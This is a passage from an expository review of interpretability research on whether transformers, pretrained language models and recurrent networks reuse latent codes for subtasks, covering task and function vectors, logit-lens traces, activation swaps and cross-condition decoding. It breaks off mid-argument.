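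Conversely, a network might add and subtract with the same weights and use a latent code to flip the sign of one number. A search for separate weights would then find none, even though the code selected the operation.

### A subspace shared by attention heads

Researchers can also remove a set of directions through which different parts of a network communicate, instead of deleting the weights for a subtask. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) did this for copying in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. If a text contains "fox plate bear", then some other words, then "fox plate" again, a network that copies should continue with "bear".

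Transformers can solve this with two attention heads in sequence. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, so "bear" contains information about "plate". The later one, called an induction head, attends to a token whose added information matches the current token. At the second "plate", it attends to "bear" and copies it. For this to work, the later head must read the directions that the earlier head writes to.

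Song and colleagues first trained small transformers on sequences with repeated stretches of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on stretches of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. A two-layer network suddenly began to generalise after about 2,000 training steps, just as the directions its first layer wrote to lined up with those its second layer read from. A one-layer network never learned to copy.

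They then edited pretrained language models. They collected the matrices that determine what the induction heads look for, and extracted the main directions those matrices read. In GPT-2, they took 50 directions, out of 768 in the residual stream. If $V$ contains these directions and $W$ is the matrix that a head uses to compare tokens, the two edits are

$$W \leftarrow W V V^{\top} \quad \text{(keep)}, \qquad W \leftarrow W(I - V V^{\top}) \quad \text{(remove)}.$$

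The "keep" edit lets a head use only the 50 shared directions, and the "remove" edit lets it use everything except them. Each edit was applied to a quarter of the model's heads. Copying accuracy fell only slightly under "keep" but sharply under "remove". The number of directions lost can't explain this difference, since "keep" discards more than 700 and "remove" only 50.

Swapping these matrices among the induction heads also did little harm, while replacing them with matrices from other heads considerably lowered the probability of the correct answer. The induction heads therefore seem to read a common format, and the model relies on it. Such a format would make it easier to reuse parts in new arrangements. But in this task the directions encode which token came before, so they are not a latent code for an operation.

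Another result comes closer to testing whether the mechanism is responsible for success on unfamiliar problems. Song and colleagues switched off 50 induction heads in several language models and asked the models to sort words into categories, given a few examples. The models still did well when the categories had ordinary names, such as "sport" or "plant". When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, accuracy fell much more than it did after switching off 50 random heads. This pattern is expected if the mechanism matters mainly for new problems, but it may show only that the models need induction heads to copy. A model can label tennis a sport without the examples, but it has to get an arbitrary symbol from the prompt.

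### Attention selects and feedforward layers execute

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* suggests where a network might go from selecting an operation's code to carrying out the operation. Each prompt lists a series of functions, followed by six symbols to transform. Some functions replace each symbol with another, and others rearrange the symbols.

Networks that wrote out each intermediate result reached nearly perfect accuracy on all 3,125 possible sequences of five replacement functions after training on 100 of them. Networks that had to give the final answer directly reached only 66%, even after training on 2,000 sequences. With one replacement and one rearrangement, however, direct answers reached 99% accuracy after training on 250 of the 625 pairs. The researchers speculate that these functions combine more easily because one changes the symbols and the other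 changes only their positions.

To find where the network computes its answer, the researchers applied its final layer to the activity after each earlier layer. The accuracy of the resulting answers jumped after feedforward layers but rarely rose after attention layers. In a one-layer network that wrote out its steps, attention went mainly to the name of the next function and the symbol that function should transform. The researchers concluded that attention selects the function and the feedforward layer executes it.

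This account is plausible but rests on observation. The network's final layer detects finished answers well but could miss partial work done by attention. One could test the account by replacing what attention fetches from one function's name with what it would have fetched from another's. If the feedforward layer executes whatever function attention selects, the network should apply the substituted function to the same symbols.

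### Moving a code from one run to another

The same kind of substitution would be the decisive test for a latent code. In Kobayashi and colleagues' grid, the network trains on AB and BD but never on AD. Suppose that the activity $h$ on AB contains a part $u_B$ for subtask B, and that $u_D$ is the corresponding part for D, estimated from pairs in training. The edit is

$$h' = h - u_B + u_D.$$

If the network uses this code, it should now perform AD on the same input. It would not be enough for the network to stop performing AB, because almost any damage could cause that. The edit should also leave A intact, and a random change of the same size should not produce AD. Because AD is held out and $u_D$ comes from other pairs, success would show that a code learned in familiar combinations can produce the right behaviour in a new one. The test would be most informative in a network that also solves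 AD without the edit.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) uses a score suited to such tests, called the indirect effect. It measures how far an edit moves the probability of the target answer from its original value toward its value in a normal run on the target task. If the probability is 0.02 before the edit, 0.65 after it, and 0.92 in the normal run, the score is 0.63 divided by 0.90, or 0.7. The paper applies the score to transformers trained on two-step problems. In such problems, moving a hidden state may change the result of the first step, which is the input to the second, without changing either operation.

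Changing the input is easier than changing the mechanism, but less informative. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on 48 of 49 pairs of operators such as XOR and AND. One test alters the input to change one operator and checks whether the network preserves the other. In one version of this test, it did so in 94% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that the network treats the operators separately, but it doesn't identify the internal code involved.

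Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, directly edited the internal activity of a small transformer that learns the meanings of symbols and functions from examples in each prompt. For instance, if A is red, B is blue, D is pink and "A S D" gives "pink red", the network should infer that S swaps its arguments, so "B S A" gives "red blue". It was 98% accurate on 2,000 test prompts whose full sets of definitions did not appear in training, although individual definitions could.

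To trace how the network does this, Tang and colleagues disabled all but one of the heads that process the prompt and measured how much of the correct behaviour remained. They then disabled the heads that mattered, along with others that had a similar function, and checked that information about position disappeared later in the network. Some heads mark each colour with the position of its symbol in the question, so red gets "third" and blue gets "first". Others use the example to determine which position should supply the next colour, which for S is the third and then the first. A final head matches the two kinds of information and outputs the colour. When the researchers swapped position information inside the network, the final head's attention moved as this account predicts.

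This edit is close to the decisive test, because a function in this task is essentially a list of positions. But the network reads that list from an example in the prompt, so the edit shows how it follows a new definition and is weaker evidence about whether it has stored reusable codes for operations learned in training. In the experiment with the game Alchemy described in the previous section, Mittal and colleagues did change one component of the rules by copying part of a code, but this worked only in a network built to pass everything it learned from the examples through one vector.

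A failed swap in an ordinary transformer can be hard to interpret, because the network may store the same information in several places. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a language model in which a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activity at a single position never transferred another task, at any of 28 layers. Replacing the activity at all the example outputs at once worked in up to 96% of cases for tasks with similar output formats. Successful swaps need controls too. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) compares swaps in a learned subspace with swaps in subspaces of the same dimension that are random or come from unrelated tasks.

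None of these experiments moves a stored code for one subtask into a held-out combination in an ordinary transformer. This omission matters because a network may handle familiar and new tasks differently, as Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden source. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of one biased die from a fixed set, and the network had to predict the next roll.

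For each familiar source, Yan and colleagues calculated a task vector, the average activity for that source minus the overall average. When the sequence is still too short to identify the source, the network's activity contains a mixture of these vectors, weighted roughly by each source's probability. As the sequence gets longer, the mixture settles on the vector for the true source. Yan and colleagues also proved that two more transformer layers could turn such a mixture into nearly ideal predictions. The theorem concerns what a network could compute, so it doesn't establish that editing the mixture would change the predictions.

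When training included enough different sources, the networks could also predict sources that were absent from training well. But the activity behind these predictions lay almost at right angles to the task vectors. An unfamiliar die differs from a new combination of familiar dice, so this result may not apply to AD. Still, in a network like this, a swap that worked between familiar tasks might do nothing for a new one, because the network represents the new task mostly in other directions.

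## Subtasks inside pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn from enormous amounts of general text, and they can perform far more operations than the small networks in the earlier experiments. Researchers usually study these operations by putting examples in a prompt. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow", although the prompt never states the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning.

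### A vector that stands for a task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether a single vector can encode the rule in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran a model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. If the vector encodes the rule and not just an answer about plums, the model should produce "Yellow".

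The method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, across 18 tasks and in models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without the vector or the examples, accuracy was 10% to 20%. Hendel and colleagues call such a vector a task vector.

In another test, the prompt's examples showed how to pick the last item in a list, but the inserted vector came from picking the first. LLaMA-style models performed the inserted task with 78% accuracy, even though they could have followed the examples instead. The previous section described this kind of swap as the best test of whether a network uses a code, though both operations here are familiar to the models.

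In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head must carry information about the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads for each task and called the sum a function vector.

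Adding a function vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These results cover only queries that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. The antonym vector made GPT-J complete "When I think of x, I usually" with an antonym of x 61% of the time.

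These experiments are good evidence that pretrained models use codes for operations. How the models build these codes is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, and describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

### Adding vectors to make a new task

If the codes have additive structure, it should be possible to build the vector for a combination from vectors for other tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. For the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

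$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

The calculation replaces "first" with "last" and keeps "capital". None of the three vectors comes from examples of the combined task. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on six of the eight combinations tested.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from such examples | Vector built from other tasks |
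|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The result for capitals is impressive because the constructed vector worked better than ten examples of the task. The results for past tense and plural are less impressive. If a list has five words and the vector specifies only "plural", a model that picked a word at random and gave its plural would be right about 20% of the time, not far below the observed 29%.

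Todd and colleagues suggest that the successful cases combine two different mechanisms, one for selecting a word and one for transforming it. Similarly, the small transformers in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* combined a replacement with a rearrangement more easily than they combined several replacements.

Combining two operations that both transform a word is a harder test. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) trains one vector for antonyms and another for translation into French, then adds them. It reports that the sum remains competitive on the combined task, although a vector trained on ten examples of that task does better.

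These two operations usually give the same answer in either order, so the test avoids the problem with Fehr and Torr's summed identifiers, which lost the order. To represent order, a model would need something like Smolensky's role vectors, with one role for each position in the sequence.

### Two subtasks in one prompt

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, instead started with prompts for combined tasks and looked for the separate subtasks inside the model. They built 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then capitalising it, and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model five examples like "fast → Slow", without the intermediate answer, "slow".

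#### Hiding the examples

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues prevented the models from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onward, so the remaining layers had to rely on what the model had already learned about the task. The models could not do the task when the examples were hidden from the start, but hiding them only in the last layers had little effect. When the hiding started in the middle layers, the models often gave the intermediate answer, "slow". As it started later, they gave "slow" less often and the final answer, "Slow", more often, so the accuracy curves for the two answers crossed in an X shape. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learn the rule for one subtask in earlier layers and the rule for the other in later layers.

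The experiment shows that different parts of the task become available at different depths, but it is weaker evidence for two separate codes. A model that was gradually forming a single code for "capitalised antonym" might also produce "slow" halfway through, because most words are in lower case.

Yang and colleagues found a related pattern with 69 realistic instructions in which they hid only the constraints. Compliance with format requirements rose sharply when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had access to the constraints up to layers 17 to 20, while compliance with tone or content requirements improved more gradually. Models may therefore tend to determine formatting in later layers, whatever else the task involves.

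#### Moving a combined vector into a single subtask

To look for reusable codes, Yang and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the final token over 100 prompts for a combined task. They inserted this average into prompts for one of the subtasks, with no examples, and measured how much of the benefit of having examples it recovered:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

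For instance, if accuracy is 10% without examples, 90% with them and 70% with the vector, the strength is 0.75. The researchers tried every layer and kept the best result for each subtask. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Combined task | Strength for step 1 | Strength for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Last item in a list, then capitalise | 0.44 | 0.99 |
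| Last item in a list, then name its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Antonym, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Country of a landmark, then translate into Spanish | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The average strength was 0.66 across the six tasks that Yang and colleagues highlight, and about 0.60 across all 15. In the other three models, the average over all tasks was between 0.48 and 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B, every combined vector recovered at least one of its subtasks almost completely, with a strength of 0.88 or more, but the strength for the other subtask was usually much lower.

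Capitalising scored 0.24 when the other step was finding an antonym and 0.99 when it was choosing the last item. Yang and colleagues suggest that some subtasks may be more entangled with the step before them. But the test itself could produce this difference. If the vector for "antonym, then capitalise" specifies both steps perfectly, the model should answer "Slow" when given "fast", but the correct answer for the capitalising task is "Fast". The vector for "last item, then capitalise" should still give the correct answer, because the last item in a one-word input is the word itself.

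A low strength could therefore mean that the vector lacks a subtask, or that it contains both subtasks and the unwanted one interferes. The near-zero score for Spanish fits the second explanation, because a model that looks for the country of an everyday word before translating it will get the translation wrong. Counting how often the model answered "Slow" would help to distinguish between the two explanations. The results show that part of a combined code can be reused, but not that the code has two parts that each work alone.

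### Reading the intermediate answer

A vector for an operation is different from a vector for an intermediate answer. In "fast → Slow", a vector for "find the antonym" should be much the same for any input word, while a vector for the intermediate answer "slow" depends on the input. Here, "latent code" refers only to the vector for the operation. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly defines a task vector as containing no explicit information about the test input.

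Researchers often look for intermediate answers with the logit lens, the method from the previous section that applies a model's last step to earlier layers. That step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so the lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the labels as a probe might. Results are often reported as reciprocal ranks, which are 1 if the intermediate answer has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on.

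When Yang and colleagues applied the lens to their two-step tasks, the intermediate answer's score typically peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer's score overtook it in later layers. For "name the capital, then write it in lower case", "Paris" gave way to "paris". This suggests that the model carries out the steps in order. However, "Paris" and "paris" probably have similar vectors, so a high score for one may partly reflect the other. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order for questions that combine two facts, where the intermediate and final answers are less alike.

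Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found more mixed results. They used 18 two-step tasks, including arithmetic, translation and questions about films and books, and studied cases where the model could do each step separately. They excluded examples where the answers they wanted to tell apart began with the same token.

When Llama 3 3B translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym clearly appeared before the translation. But the model could correctly give the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director. For "add a number, then double", the trace of the sum depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100. The trace was clearly present or clearly absent in 82% of individual examples, meaning that the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some point or never reached the top ten.

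Trace strength was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Many wrong answers also came with a clear trace, so reaching the intermediate answer was not enough to get the final answer right. These results don't measure how latent codes relate to generalisation, because the trace is an intermediate answer and the prompts contained ten examples of the combined task.

### What a missing trace means

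If a model answers correctly but the logit lens finds no intermediate answer, the model might have gone straight from the question to the final answer, or it might have computed the intermediate answer in a form that the logit lens can't read.

Khandelwal and Pavlick favour the direct route and support it with a geometric measurement. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit one fixed vector that, when added to the model's input vector for a question, would give its output vector for the answer. They then tested it on the remaining examples. The better this worked, the weaker the trace tended to be (r² = 0.65). They found similar correlations in four other models, from 0.61 to 0.75. If adding one vector gets close to the answer, the model may not need an intermediate step.

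This is suggestive, but the correlation covers only 12 tasks and fell to 0.30 with a different decoding method. The type of answer could also explain part of the correlation. Years of birth probably have similar output vectors, so one fixed vector can be close to all of them without capturing a link between films and years. The same tasks are hard for the lens because it detects a name by its first token, and a model could represent Martin Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely next word.

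#### Information that the lens misses

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives direct evidence that the lens can miss answers. In one test, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to give the first letter of a word. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the lens put the right letter in its top ten at most 8% of the time. A small nonlinear probe reached 91%, compared with 35% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the information was present but not in a form that the model's last step could decode.

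Nadaf compared the lens with function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. In ten of the 72 task-model pairs, the vector made the model perform the task although the lens could not find the answer in a run without the vector. The nonlinear probe found it in five of those ten. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted a right answer anywhere in the first few generated tokens for the vector but checked only one token for the lens. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector gave 88% accuracy, yet the lens reached at most 8% even when the vector was added. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's next-token prediction, so the model probably often wrote something else before the capital.

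The lens is an even poorer guide to codes for operations. Nadaf found that vectors that steered a model with over 90% accuracy still decoded mostly into unrelated tokens. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the vector for capitals decoded into city names such as "Moscow" and "Bangkok", while the vector for French decoded into nonsense but still worked. An operation need not resemble any word, so finding no trace of it with the lens isn't evidence against a latent code.

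#### Moving an intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the traces affect the model's output, by copying activity between tasks that share a step. For example, one run turns "bogus" into "authentic" and then into Spanish, while another turns "philosophical" into "practical" and then into German. They took the activity from the place in the German run where "practical" was easiest to read and inserted it into the Spanish run. The model should then translate "practical" into Spanish if the activity carried only the intermediate answer, but produce the German word, "praktisch", if it also carried the operation of translating into German.

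The new word's Spanish and German translations both became more likely. On the researchers' measure, the original answer lost 0.95 on average, while the Spanish translation gained 0.20 and the German gained 0.24. The copied activity therefore seems to have contained "practical" and, at least some of the time, information about the target language or the German word itself. The original answer's large loss shows that the edit also did a lot of damage.

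In some tasks, such edits had less effect on examples with no trace. This is evidence that the model isn't using a readable intermediate answer on those examples. It could still be using an unreadable one, because inserting a code in the wrong form might also have little effect. Both explanations remain possible for films and directors. A more informative test than the lens would be to train a probe to identify directors, test it on films outside its training set, and then swap codes between films.

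Even a clear trace of an intermediate answer may not be a step in the calculation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions that combine up to four facts. They copied a hidden state into another prompt and had the model describe it in words. On four-fact questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They did not see this reversal on two-fact questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later. Descriptions from early layers can be noisy, but the reversal remained after filtering. The order seen in two-step tasks may therefore not extend to longer chains.

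### When both steps work but the combination fails

Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model fails a combination although it can do each step. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, but it barely changed between 70 and 405 billion parameters. In another family, OLMo 2, it fell from 74% to 49% between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

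Part of the gap comes from the models' difficulty inferring the task. The prompts gave examples without naming the operations, and ten pairs of films and years may not make it obvious that each year is the director's year of birth. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to eliminating it. A gap remained for the models they tested, so part of it probably also comes from difficulty carrying out the operations.

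Models trained to reason in writing had a smaller gap. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. A model that writes down an intermediate answer can read it back as ordinary text, so it doesn't need to keep the answer in a form that later layers can use. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures may not hold for newer ones.

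### Whether a combination is really new

In Kobayashi and colleagues' grid, AD is known to be a held-out pair because the researchers chose the training data. Nobody can establish that a combination was absent from an ordinary pretrained model's training text. Developers often keep that text private, and it is too large for anyone to read. Even when it is public, one can search it for a string but not for an operation. A search for "fast → Slow" would miss a dictionary of capitalised antonyms, a word puzzle, or a piece of code that does the same thing, so finding nothing would not show that the combination was absent.

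A further problem is that the prompts included examples of each combined task, five in Yang and colleagues' study and ten in Khandelwal and Pavlick's, so only the input was new. Khandelwal and Pavlick say that they do not test the link with compositional generalisation. Todd and colleagues' vector sums come closer to testing unseen combinations, because the model receives no examples of the combined task, but naming the capital of the last country in a list could still have occurred in training.

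Questions about facts are easier to control, because researchers can search for names. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues studied questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Because a model might have learned to associate "Scarlett Johansson" with "United States" directly, they removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This makes a shortcut less likely, but it can't rule out every indirect association.

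Invented facts give stronger control because any combination that includes a new fact must also be new. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This is good evidence that pretrained models can combine facts internally, and that knowing two facts is not enough to combine them this way.

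Zhang and Chen (2026) built the whole training text for *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions if the intermediate item had never appeared in a two-step example. They then designed networks that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate answer to the second run as an ordinary input token. Two of three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. This suggests that a network can reuse an intermediate answer more easily if the answer arrives in a form that the next step already accepts. But when the networks were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy on these questions rose and then declined, even though they could still recall the two facts each question combined.

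Another approach is to put all the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people and matched each of three other people to one of the first three born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

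All these experiments withhold combinations of facts, but the operations, such as looking up a year of birth, are familiar to the model. They show how hard it can be to pass an intermediate answer to a second step, but they don't test whether a model can combine codes for two operations it has never used together.

More recent and capable models provide some evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic, whose researchers applied the method to Claude, several later operations can use the same representation of a concept such as "France", including recalling the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude could still speak fluently and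 recall simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. However, "France" is an intermediate answer. Its reuse shows that several operations can take the same input, but not whether Claude has equally reusable codes for the operations themselves.

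## Evidence from cognitive tasks and brain recordings

Neuroscientists also ask whether a system performs a task by combining reusable internal parts. A person who can look towards a light can quickly learn to look in the opposite direction, apparently by adding "do the opposite" to a familiar skill. *Cognitive Control*, a review of how brains represent tasks, describes the view that such parts should do the same job in every task that uses them. Researchers have looked for these parts in people, monkeys and artificial networks trained on laboratory tasks.

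### Two measures of a reusable code

The first measure is cross-condition generalisation, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear decoder to distinguish two values of a variable in some conditions, then test it in others. This resembles scoring a probe on held-out combinations, but the test conditions are usually new only to the decoder, because the animal or network has already practised every condition.

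Suppose an animal must choose the stronger or the weaker of two signals, which may be lights or sounds. We record two neurons. With lights, their activity is (0, 0) for "stronger" and (4, 0) for "weaker", so a decoder trained on lights draws its line where the first neuron's activity is 2. Here are three possible arrangements for sounds:

| Arrangement | "Stronger", sounds | "Weaker", sounds | Decoder trained on all four points | Cross-condition accuracy | Parallelism score |
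|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Turned | (3, 5) | (3, 1) | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Shifted | (3, 3) | (7, 3) | 100% | 50% | 1 |

An ordinary decoder succeeds in all three, but only the aligned arrangement lets a decoder trained on lights work for sounds.

The last column gives the second measure, the parallelism score, which shows whether a change of subtask moves the activity in the same direction in every context. If $v_i$ is the difference between the vectors for "weaker" and "stronger" in context $i$, the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

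$$\text{PS} = \text{average of } \cos(v_i, v_j) \text{ for } i \neq j$$

In the shifted arrangement, the score is perfect but the decoder still fails, because changing from lights to sounds also moves the activity along the first neuron's axis. Uselis and colleagues' theorem on additive structure requires the two changes to be at right angles, and here they are not.

Alignment also limits what a linear readout can distinguish. It can pick out "stronger with lights or weaker with sounds" in the turned arrangement but not in the aligned one. Bernardi and colleagues recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched, without any cue, between two sets of rules for the same four pictures. In the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the coding of several variables, including which set of rules applied, generalised across conditions, yet linear decoders could still read many other groupings of the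 conditions.

### Shared dynamics in recurrent networks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, went beyond decoding and examined how a network carries out its subtasks. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 15 tasks. Most tasks involve a direction on a circle. In MemoryPro, for instance, the network must remember a direction and then respond in it, while in MemoryAnti it must respond in the opposite direction. Leaving out noise, the activity $h$ changes according to

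$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \sigma(W_{\text{rec}} h + W_{\text{in}} u + b).$$

The input $u$ includes 15 numbers that encode the task, with a one for the current task and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying them by $W_{\text{in}}$ selects one column of weights, which the network adds at every moment of the trial. This column is a latent code by design, since the network receives no other information about which task to perform. The design does not show that tasks with a common subtask use the same mechanism, which still has to be tested.

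Driscoll and colleagues looked for that machinery in fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. To remember a direction, the networks used a ring of fixed points, roughly one for each direction. The activity settled at one point on the ring and stayed there until it was time to respond. The researchers call reusable structures like this "dynamical motifs".

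To test whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers blended one task's input into the other's in 20 small steps and followed the fixed points. The points moved smoothly between two categorisation tasks, which showed that these tasks shared a motif. Between two tasks with different demands, the relevant point jumped. A different route between the inputs might have avoided the jump, so the method is better at showing sharing than at ruling it out. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a lack of space is probably not the reason for sharing.

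The researchers then silenced groups of units. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response and left their earlier stages largely intact. Silencing a group involved in "opposite" responses had little effect on tasks without them. This is good evidence that the networks rely on separate parts for separate subtasks. But when units could also take negative values, similar groups no longer corresponded to individual units, so silencing units one group at a time would be a poor way to find them.

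How much a network shares between tasks also depends on the tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 recurrent networks, each trained on five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping directions of activity for four of the tasks. For the fifth, which presents the options one after another and so requires memory, they used directions nearly at right angles to the rest.

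#### Learning a new task through its code

Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze them, and then trained only a new input column for MemoryAnti. The networks learned the task quickly. Pretraining on just two tasks, one with "opposite" responses and one with memory, worked about as well as pretraining on all 14. Networks that had not been pretrained on "opposite" responses learned much more slowly or failed to learn the task.

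This shows that familiar parts are enough for the new task and that a single vector can activate them. It does not test immediate generalisation, because training on the new task adjusts every number in the vector, which has one for each unit (256 in the networks analysed). The vector can also do more than select existing parts, since some networks that had never been trained on "opposite" responses eventually learned them through changes to the vector alone, by developing a new fixed point.

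The problem is greater in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024). Their network multiplies the input by several weight matrices and mixes the results, using one gate for each matrix:

$$y = \sum_{p} c_p W_p x$$

This has the same form as the hypernetwork behind Kobayashi and colleagues' grid, but the network must discover both the gates $c_p$ and the matrices $W_p$. It receives no signal indicating which task is current or when the task changes. Sandbrink and colleagues made the gates learn much faster than the weights and added penalties that discourage negative gates and keep the gates' total size near one. Each matrix gradually specialised in one task, and the gates learned to switch between the matrices. This specialisation made the gates change faster, and well-separated gates kept the matrices from being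 overwritten.

After training on tasks A, B and C in turn, the network trained on the sums A+B, A+C and B+C. It learned the sums much faster than a version without the penalties and the faster gates. A second test, with new tasks made from rows of the old matrices and a separate gate for each row, gave a similar result.

The natural explanation is that the gates come to select the right constituents, but the weights also kept learning during the new tasks. An exact sum of two learned matrices requires both gates to equal one, whereas the penalty favours a smaller total, so the weights may well have adjusted too. Freezing the weights would show how much the gates can do alone.

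### Instructions for unfamiliar tasks

A written instruction can supply the latent code for a task the network has never practiced. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained recurrent networks on 45 of 50 tasks and tested them on the other five, repeating this with different tasks held out. A pretrained language model turned each instruction into a vector, and a trained linear map reduced that vector to 64 numbers.

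| What the network receives | Accuracy on the first attempt at unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary vector for each task | 39% |
| A list of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| Instruction processed by GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 68% |
| Instruction processed by SBERT (300 million parameters) | 83% |
| A vector built by hand from ten properties of the tasks | 88% |

The arbitrary vectors give a baseline of 39% because all tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. SBERT probably did well because its training included judging how the meanings of sentences relate. When Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks from the same family at once, the larger SBERT network's accuracy fell to 71%, about the same as with the hand-built vectors.

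They then measured cross-condition generalisation on the held-out tasks. For example, they trained a decoder to distinguish "choose the stronger" from "choose the weaker" for one type of stimulus and tested it on the other. Higher decoding scores correlated with better performance (r = 0.61, or about 37% of the variation shared). Working back from the reported p-value gives about 450 data points, which matches nine kinds of network on 50 tasks. The correlation therefore mixes differences between networks with differences between tasks, and some tasks may be hard for both the network and the decoder.

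Much of the structure also came from the language model. In the SBERT networks, the structure was already in the language model's middle layers, before the instruction reached the recurrent network. A decoder may therefore partly be reading the structure of the input, as in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments with written instructions. Giving a network the instruction for a different unseen task lowered both its accuracy and its decoding score, which shows that the instruction matters. Counting how often the network correctly followed the substituted instruction would have been more informative.

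Another of their experiments comes closer to the decisive test described earlier, in which a code from familiar tasks produces a held-out combination. They calculated the vector for an unseen task from three practised ones:

$$v_{\text{weaker, type 1}} = v_{\text{weaker, type 2}} - v_{\text{stronger, type 2}} + v_{\text{stronger, type 1}}$$

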